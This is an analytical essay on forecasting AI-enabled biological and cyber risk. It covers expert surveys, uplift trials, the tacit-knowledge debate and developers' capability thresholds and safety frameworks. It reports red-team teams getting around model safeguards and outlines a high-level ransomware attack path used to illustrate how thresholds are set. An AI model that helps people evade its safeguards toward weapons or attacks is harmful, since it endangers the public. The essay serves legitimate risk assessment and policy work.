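A mistaken forecast matters more when governments might use it to time their safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The institute called it the largest study of expert views on whether language models might enable biological weapons. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME article that WISH Pittsburgh republished.

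Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 scenarios, each of which assumed that language models had shown a particular ability. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% in the scenario where a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Some of the other abilities raised the estimate about as much, and the generalists' results were similar.

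Most experts in the study thought models would probably reach these levels between 2030 and 2040, and most participants expected models to meet the virology condition after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, which developed the test, to compare models with human teams. OpenAI's o3 matched the top team in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The institute judged that models had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

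The experts were therefore wrong by at least five years about something that was about to happen. Much of the error came from not knowing what existing models could already do. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the test's makers were surprised to find that models had begun to surpass experts a year earlier. A biologist who had not followed the latest models, and had no published comparison with human teams, could easily think the models were much less capable than they were. Better information about existing models might have corrected the forecast without any improvement in forecasting skill.

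The study also considered safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. With protections against misuse of the models and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

The date forecast has been scored, but the risk estimates are almost impossible to score. If the annual risk stayed the same for ten years, the chance of no such epidemic in that time would be 97% at 0.3% a year and 86% at 1.5% a year. Ten years without one would therefore be only about 1.13 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one, which is very weak evidence for the lower estimate.

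A later survey gives some reason to doubt the jump to 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after the institute had published the o3 result. Their median estimate for 2028 was again a 0.3% risk of an outbreak causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. If they had applied the earlier conditional estimate, their answer should have been much closer to 1.5%. The respondents were a different group, and some may not have known about or trusted the test result. But the earlier experts may also have overestimated how much a test score would change their minds.

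This second survey was mainly meant to predict the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Here the forecasters made the opposite mistake, expecting 12% of novices with only the internet to complete the three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had language models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, while virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. The groups of forecasters were small, so their ranking is uncertain.

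The two errors are compatible. Experts underestimated the models' knowledge, which the virology test measures, and forecasters overestimated how much that knowledge would help novices, which the trial measured. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their risk estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They expected 7% of novices with models to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

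### Do experts always underestimate progress?

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that AI capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect". Several results in the table fit this description, but people tend to change "often" to "always" when they repeat the claim, and the record does not support the stronger version.

The choice of questions explains part of the pattern. Researchers build benchmarks around things that models cannot yet do, so the first scores are usually low. Because a record score cannot fall, an early forecast can be too low by much more than it can be too high. When the best score on MATH was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high, but it could be 87 points too low. Even a forecaster whose medians were too high as often as too low would make more large underestimates than large overestimates.

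People also remember the spectacular misses. Minerva's result became a standard example of unexpected progress, but people rarely mention the same contest's overly optimistic forecast for altered images. Correct forecasts, such as the one for FrontierMath, give people little to talk about.

Results from a broader set of questions are less dramatic. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. It also cites an earlier analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect progress too soon. Those questions predate the recent growth in language models, so the results may not apply to today's forecasters, but they suggest that forecasters do not always underestimate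 AI progress.

How well experts appear to forecast also depends on who is counted as an expert. In 2022 Steinhardt thought, based on informal conversations, that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters. A year later he found that AI experts who had registered numerical forecasts appeared to have done better than the superforecasters. He suspects that effort and selection both played a part, since people who volunteer a forecast may know more than those who give an opinion in conversation.

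The panels' medians for new, difficult benchmarks on which models score poorly have been too low often enough that a planner should allow more room for high scores. A planner should not make the same adjustment to every forecast, because it would have made the forecast for the laboratory trial worse. It would have improved the revenue forecast, however, so whether it helps does not depend simply on whether a forecast is about a test or the real world.

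### Why long-range estimates are decades apart

Forecasts of human-level AI have much less of a track record, and they vary far more. The main estimates come from surveys of AI researchers by the research project AI Impacts, the institute's expert panel and Metaculus. The AI Digest respondents answered a similar question.

| Group and date | Target | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 |
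| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Full automation of labour | 2164 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Same | 2116 |
| AI Digest respondents, start of 2025 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2030 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Artificial general intelligence, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Metaculus, 2020 | Artificial general intelligence, by the platform's criteria | about 2070 |
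| Metaculus, February 2026 | Same | 2033 |

Some of the disagreement arises because the targets differ. Full automation of labour requires employers to adopt the machines as well as developers to build them, which could justify a later date. But adoption alone does not easily explain a gap of 69 years within one survey. The gap suggests that many respondents answered each question by intuition, without checking whether their answers were consistent.

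In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' median year of 2050 for artificial general intelligence assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that it exists. The experts' median probability of such agreement was 80%. Someone who held both views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, so their unconditional median would be later than 2050.

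Metaculus defines AGI by four concrete criteria, which Sarma and colleagues consider easier to meet than many other definitions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the criteria are too strict because they include robotics, and too lax because they do not require long independent work or new scientific insights. A model could therefore transform office work but fail on robotics, and one that met all four criteria might still be unable to do a scientist's job.

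Sarma and colleagues report that framing the same definition differently can move the median forecast by 10 to 15 years. The AI Impacts estimate moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Those two surveys asked similar questions, so the move probably reflects a change of opinion, but someone comparing two differently worded surveys could not tell whether opinion or wording had caused a change of that size.

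One of the panel's questions described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked which scenario would fit best. The institute first reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, a reader objected that a scenario can be the best match without coming true, and the institute agreed to correct the report. The question also asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. A respondent who was certain that 30% would choose rapid progress should therefore answer 30%, which is a predicted share of panellists, not a probability.

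The choice of respondents may matter as much as the wording of the question. AI Digest's readers and the researchers in the 2023 survey forecast nearly the same milestone about a year apart, and their medians differ by 17 years. Respondents to both kinds of survey are partly self-selected. People who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasting platforms attract people interested in technology. Experts with similar knowledge also disagree. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

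Most of these estimates have moved earlier over the years, but they sometimes move later. In the year to February 2026, the Metaculus median and the date by which forecasters saw a 25% chance both moved two years later. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the *AI 2027* team, reported slightly shorter timelines. Such shifts are much smaller than the differences between groups, and probably too small to justify a change of plan.

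The forecasts for human-level AI have not resolved, so nobody can yet tell which forecasters are right. A good record of predicting next year's benchmark scores is only indirect evidence of skill at predicting the 2040s. Sarma and colleagues mention an older finding, from a limited set of predictions, that forecasters tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked. The researchers' median in 2023 was 24 years ahead, and so was the panel experts' median in 2026. The Metaculus forecast has fallen below that range, to seven years.

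## Controlled trials: do models help people with dangerous biology?

Benchmark scores and time horizons measure what models can do by themselves. To find out how much models help people, researchers run controlled trials. They randomly assign participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and give everyone the same task. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated or better-informed ones might mostly choose the model, and researchers couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the model or the people.

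The trials differ in how they measure success. In some, experts grade a written plan, or software marks answers to questions. In others, participants do practical work on tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, and staff test what they produce. Written tasks are cheaper and quicker, but they may not test the hardest part.

An early study shows why the internet-only group is necessary. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence, describes how Soice and colleagues gave chatbots to small groups of students without scientific training and asked them to explore how someone might plan a biological attack. Soice's team concluded that language models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. But every group had chatbots, so the study could not show whether the students would have found the same information with a search engine.

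### RAND's red-team study

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, added the missing comparison. The RAND study, published in January 2024, tested two models from the summer of 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It is still worth studying because the researchers published every team's score, so readers can calculate how much help the study could have missed.

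In the main part of the study, 12 teams of three researchers each played attackers in one of four invented scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had model A, and one also had model B. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan, but they did not carry out any of it.

Four experts in biology and four in security then rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They met to discuss their differences before giving final scores. A plan's viability score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, so a fatal flaw in either area lowered the score more than it would in an ordinary average. For example, a plan with scores of 9 and 1 gets a 3 instead of a 5.

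Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52 and teams with a model averaged 3.30, a difference of −0.22. If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, where the "satisfactory" part of the scale begins.

Safeguards may explain part of the result. Model A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. Model B answered more freely, but its users spent time getting past its restrictions and checking its answers. The study tested the models with the safeguards ordinary users would encounter, and versions without safeguards might have helped more.

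Three extra teams worked on one of the scenarios with a model. Two had little experience with biology or language models and got the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15 teams. The third was skilled at getting around safeguards and scored highest, but Mouton and colleagues attribute its success mainly to careful reading rather than to the model. Its score is also less reliable, because fewer experts rated its plan and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, a team's make-up seemed to matter more than access to a model.

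### How much help the study could have missed

A p-value of 0.64 does not show that the models were useless. The four internet teams' scores had a variance of 0.34, and the eight model teams' scores had a variance of 0.99. Welch's test, which allows the two groups to differ in spread, gives a standard error for the difference of

√(0.34/4 + 0.99/8) = 0.46.

With so few teams, a 95% interval extends about 2.24 standard errors either way. It runs from about −1.25 to +0.80 points.

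The models could therefore have lowered the average score by more than a point or raised it by 0.8. A rise of 0.8 would take the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, which moves it from "untenable" to "problematic" on the scale. A security agency would want to know about an improvement of that size. The interval does exclude the 3.5-point gain that the average plan would have needed to become satisfactory.

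Comparing teams only with others in the same scenario makes the interval wider still, from −1.41 to +0.97. If scores vary this much between teams, the true benefit must be about 1.4 points for a study of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. All these figures account only for chance differences between teams, not for the possibility that researchers who play attackers plan differently from real attackers.

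### The unmeasured distance

Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not usefully help plan a biological attack, but noted that they had not measured how far short the models fell. This is the study's most important limitation for forecasting, because a model that is almost useful can produce the same null result as one that is far from useful.

The RAND study's null result in January 2024 did not show how much time was left to prepare, because the study did not measure how close language models were to helping people with dangerous biology or how fast they were approaching that point. The next generation of models might have reached it, or it might have taken more than five.

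Even if researchers repeat the trial with each new model, a run of null results could end with little warning, because uplift can stay near zero while models improve. People who get better answers from a search engine than from a model will rely on the search engine, as the users of model A did. The model can then get much better without changing what they achieve, until it overtakes the search engine and uplift begins to rise.

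Researchers can better estimate how far models are from giving dangerous help by recording how many steps participants complete and where the model's advice goes wrong. They can also compare models with each other. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The two models came out about four months apart, so the result also gives a rate of improvement on this task.

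The pilot was about programming, and METR's staff published it as an early note with less review than their full papers. In biology, the same design would show how quickly models are becoming more helpful. It would also avoid a growing problem with internet-only groups, where researchers have to block the AI answers that search engines now include.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hands-on trials were slow to appear. In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory began testing how GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) described this work as one of only a handful of such efforts. The first hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants.

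Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. This is the trial whose results forecasters had overestimated. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

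Participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no laboratory instruction. They knew which group they were in, because there is no placebo for a chatbot, but the staff who tested their samples did not. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

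Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without (6.6%).

These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. The internet group's rate was only 6.6%, and at that rate the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or raised it to about 17%.

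Several other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the model group reached the step. They later pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered.

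Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes with some confidence from its main result that there was no large effect, which seems about right. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, respondents associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold effect is well outside the pooled interval, but that interval applies only to novices using mid-2025 models.

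The trial was easier than a real project in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project, and the researchers simplified some of the tasks. It was harder in other ways, because participants worked alone, had only eight weeks and could not study at home.

### High test scores and failed experiments

Models' results on written tests were far stronger than these. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on the parts of the Virology Capabilities Test they took, while the latest models scored 55% to 61%.

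Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also found that models greatly improved novices' performance on computer-based tasks. The study used models from the same period as the laboratory trial and eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they scored higher than experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

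The comparison with experts is less impressive than it looks because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was also small. Ten people did the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without models, and another 47 did the programming tasks. But these weaknesses alone can't easily explain an effect this large.

Both sets of results can be true. A virology question, like those in the water-testing exam, already contains the relevant details, whereas a novice in the laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and describe it well enough to get a useful answer. Novices can lose much of the benefit of a model's ability at this step. Models working alone often scored higher than Zhang and colleagues' novices did with help from such models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, though one might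 have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment.

Novices also have trouble spotting mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the laboratory trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often quickly gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". A novice might spend a week on an answer that an expert might reject in seconds. Participants' belief that the models were helping them fell between the second and eighth weeks, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

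The trial's main outcome required success in all three core tasks. As with the 20-step calibration, a model could therefore help noticeably with one part without much effect on the final count.

Written tests also contain fairly few questions about what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests whether models can choose the next step, using the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, although a one-sentence hint showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The researchers' company, Gamow Labs, built the benchmark and treats each laboratory's actual decision as the correct one, even though another choice might have been as good. Still, the results are evidence that a gap between knowledge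 and laboratory judgement remained in models of late 2026.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. If novices fail because they lack it, improving written advice will not help them much, and models' rising test scores are less alarming than they appear. If they fail because the advice is bad, the null result may not hold for the next few models.

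In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb, and to past efforts to document laboratory procedures that experts had treated as hard to convey. From these cases they list the elements of a successful technical project that a model can describe. They then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a dangerous virus, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that models could already guide motivated users.

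That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Brent and McKelvey asked the questions themselves, had no comparison group and did not test whether a novice could follow the answers. In the laboratory trial, novices had newer models and mostly failed. But the participants were ordinary volunteers, and someone determined enough to spend a year on a project may learn things that most of them did not. Averages can miss such people, as the bomb-maker's case illustrates, though a single case cannot show how common they are.

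Peppin and colleagues disagree, arguing that information is only an early part of the path to harm and that specialist training, equipment and materials remain major barriers. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. OpenAI's study of 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates, found no statistically significant uplift from GPT-4. Like RAND's study, it measured information and plans, so it cannot show how much of a barrier the practical work is. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found a similar pattern among working scientists, who use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

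Part of the disagreement comes from using "tacit knowledge" to describe very different skills. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published by SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak rank these skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without. Following a procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need mostly basic skills. They base that last claim on their own laboratory experience, not on a trial.

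The laboratory trial supports both parts of this distinction. Trainees traditionally learn the skills needed to grow cells from a mentor, yet 55% of the novices with only the internet grew cells within eight weeks. Very few, however, completed all three core tasks.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) offers the most direct evidence on what went wrong. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' chat records and notebooks for one core task, which required some choices on a computer before the practical work. According to the original coding, 56 people in the model group had made the first choice correctly, but only 12 completed the task, so most seemed to be held back by a lack of manual skill.

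The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their last attempt with a combination of choices that could have worked, so the success rate in the practical work was 12 out of 29 (41%), not 12 out of 56 (21%). Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

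Of the 60 people in the model group who got as far as requesting materials, 29 made workable choices, and 12 of those (41%) completed the task. If all 60 had chosen well and succeeded at the same rate, roughly 25 would have completed it. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. It also covers only one of the three core tasks, and most people who made workable choices still failed.

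Lack of hands-on skill and bad advice were therefore both real obstacles in 2025, but the headline result could not show how much each contributed. An assessment that assumes novices will keep failing for lack of practice relies on an effect that nobody has measured separately.

### Results that are already out of date

The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, but the paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days later, so it does not describe the models that were current at publication. Participants received GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before, so they did most of their work with older models. By the month of publication, Anthropic's newest model had more than three times GPT-5's time horizon on software tasks, though progress in software does not necessarily carry over to biology.

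Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to show how far to trust the quicker tests that developers run on each model. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place.

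Righetti notes that the plan works only if a developer can still act on a late result. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards after release. But nobody can take back an open model once people have downloaded it, so trial results that arrive six months later come too late for that model.

As models improve, a null result also loses more of its relevance than a positive one. Novices who benefit from one model will probably benefit from a better one, unless it refuses to help, but a trial that finds no benefit is little evidence about whether the model's successor would help. Yet in November 2026, more than a year after the laboratory sessions ended, Rodriguez and colleagues were still describing trials with more advanced models as future work.

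Faster trials will also have to be larger, or measure something other than complete success. If 6.6% of novices succeed with only the internet, researchers need roughly 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is about four times the size of the 2025 trial, and they would have to recruit that many people twice a year. Counting completed steps would require fewer people, because far more of them reach the intermediate stages, and would also show how close participants who didn't finish came to succeeding.

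## How capability thresholds are set and monitored

A developer deciding whether to release a model next month cannot base that decision on a laboratory trial that takes more than a year. Developers and governments therefore set capability thresholds in advance and use quicker tests to check whether a model has reached them. Setting a threshold involves six decisions, and a poor choice in any of them can make the threshold useless.

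### From a route to harm to a test result

Suppose a government worries that criminals with little skill will use language models to shut down hospitals' computers and demand payment. Its analysts start by describing the steps of such an attack. The criminals must get into a hospital's network, move from the first machine to the ones that matter, disable those, and collect the money without getting caught.

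The analysts next look for the step that stops most criminals today. Suppose it is the second, because many criminals can buy stolen passwords but few can find their way through an unfamiliar network. The analysts would then set the threshold at the ability to move through an ordinary company network without expert guidance. If they instead chose something criminals can already do, such as writing a convincing email, a model could cross the threshold without making hospitals any less safe.

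Analysts can't test this on real hospitals, so they need a measurable substitute. They might build a simulated network and count how many times in ten runs a model reaches the target. The simulation will be easier than a real attack in some ways, since no security staff are watching, and harder in others, since no human criminal corrects the model's mistakes.

Safeguards take time to build, so the analysts also need a warning level, an easier result that models should reach some time before the threshold. This might be getting halfway through the simulated network. The analysts then decide how often to test and what the company will do if a model reaches the threshold. For example, if a model reaches the target in two or more of ten runs, the company might commit to not releasing it until an outside team has spent 200 hours trying and failing to get past its safeguards.

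*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same if-then structure, taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A "key risk indicator" measures the danger (here, the successful runs) and a "key control indicator" measures the protection (the 200 hours). If a company cannot provide the required protection, it should pause development or release until it can. The paper also recommends that companies state the probability and severity of harm they accept. Without those figures, nobody can explain why the outside team should spend 200 hours rather than 20.

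### Four capabilities to watch in biology

Biology shows why tests of language models are only part of the monitoring. In its 2024 study, CNAS named four capabilities that would have the greatest effect on catastrophic biological risks from AI:

- the ability of general AI models, including language models, to give effective experimental instructions for advanced biology
- progress in automated laboratories, and in "cloud labs" that run experiments for customers, towards reducing the need for expertise
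- research on how people's genes affect their susceptibility to infectious diseases
- research on engineering viruses precisely

Evaluators can test the first directly on a language model by having experts grade its instructions or by running an uplift trial. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports one such result from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI): non-experts with models were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write feasible protocols for one difficult virology task.

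The second, laboratory automation, has to be observed in laboratories, to find out which steps still require a skilled technician and which companies check their customers and orders. CNAS found that most cloud labs, but not all, screen orders for malicious activity. Progress in automation also affects tests of language models, because a threshold that assumes users need months of bench practice will be too high once machines do that work. The last two depend on scientific research, much of it with medical uses, and on specialised design software. A government that tested only language models could miss a breakthrough in either.

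These four areas are the start of a monitoring system, but each still needs a threshold level and an action to take when that level is reached. CNAS ties one action to future developments, suggesting that the government consider licensing a narrow set of biological design tools if potentially catastrophic capabilities "begin to materialize". To apply this, an official would need to know what observation shows that they have begun to do so.

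### How far below the threshold to put the warning

If a measure doubles at a steady rate, its growth between two tests is

growth = 2^(interval/doubling time)

METR's three estimates of the doubling time for the time horizon on software tasks imply quite different growth over six months. The horizon grows by a factor of about 4.2 if it doubles every 89 days, 2.6 if it doubles every 131 days, and 1.9 if it doubles every 196 days.

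A developer can set a warning level that is reached at least one test before the threshold by dividing the threshold by this growth. For an example threshold of an eight-hour time horizon on hacking tasks, the table gives the warning level, in hours, for different testing intervals.

| Time between tests | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 6.3 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
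| Three months | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Six months | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The choice of doubling time hardly matters when a developer tests monthly, but it changes the warning level by more than a factor of two when tests are six months apart. Developers who test infrequently therefore depend much more on a forecast.

The margin also has to cover the time needed to act. If the safeguards take three months to build, the relevant period increases from six months to nine. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it grows more than eightfold over nine months, so the warning level falls to 57 minutes. If the test might also underestimate the horizon by a factor of 1.5, the warning level should be 38 minutes.

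A margin this large would put a developer on alert for models far below the threshold, perhaps for a long time if progress were slow, and staff may stop taking a permanent warning seriously. Developers can use a smaller margin if they test more often or prepare safeguards in advance.

The formula assumes steady growth, but new models arrive one at a time and some improve much more than others. Suppose a developer tests every six months, uses the 89-day rate, and finds that its best model has a horizon of 1.8 hours. That is just below the warning level of 1.9, so the developer takes no action. If the next model's horizon is ten times as long, it is 18 hours, more than twice the threshold, and the developer never saw a result in the warning range. Testing every new model, and intermediate versions during training, makes such a gap less likely but cannot rule it out, because nobody knows how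 large a jump can be.

### What three developers promised

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that links model capabilities to safeguards. They revise these documents often, so any comparison holds only for the versions compared.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the lower of its two levels, High, needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats an ability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. A threshold that cannot be measured cannot trigger safeguards, but requiring measurability could exclude an ability just because nobody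 has built a good test for it.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the company's definition of its Critical level for cyber operations, which a model can reach in two ways. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. The definition doesn't quantify "many" or "hardened", so two experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model is Critical.

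Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model crossed the main biological threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This uplift threshold leaves room for judgement about what counts as significant help. Anthropic planned a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements from further training. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to protect it more strongly against misuse and theft.

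Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 set an alert threshold below each of its "critical capability levels". Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks that year, although the company judged that the model had not reached the critical level. If a model did reach a critical level, a corporate governance body had to approve a *safety case* (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable) before wide release. This design had the most explicit warning level of the three, but the company still decided for itself whether the safety case was good enough.

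In a December 2025 paper, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%, so companies could make up much of their shortfall with methods already in use.

No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it accepts. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major actions, including pauses in development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already listed, which is a serious omission because nobody can predict all of a new model's abilities.

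These scores measure companies' written commitments. A company may do more or less than it promises, and the criteria come from industries with decades more practice, so the low scores are weak evidence about how safe any company is. They are stronger evidence that outsiders cannot use the frameworks to predict what a company will do when a model crosses a threshold.

OpenAI had also reserved the right to change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company promised that before any change it would confirm that the risks had changed, and that it would announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The reasoning is that a safeguard on one product achieves less when an equally dangerous product is available without it. But if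 several companies follow the same rule, each can cite another's lower standard. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, preferred the new version's structure to the old one's, but also objected that its sections on safeguards did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. In the hospital example, this would be like requiring "an outside test" without specifying the 200 hours.

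Vague wording matters more now that laws refer to these documents. A Californian law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises less is harder to fine. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for the Californian and European rules but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. By August, it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

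### Cyber operations, where the trend outran the forecasts

AISI measures time horizons for hacking much as METR does for software, but focuses on the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated the doubling time for some cyber tasks at roughly eight months, a figure the British government gave in December, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI's estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether they are part of a new, faster trend.

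A developer who set a six-month margin from the November estimate would have allowed for growth by a factor of 1.7. The February estimate implied a factor of 2.4, and the two new models were ahead of that. The margin would have been too small within a few months, even though it came from the best public data.

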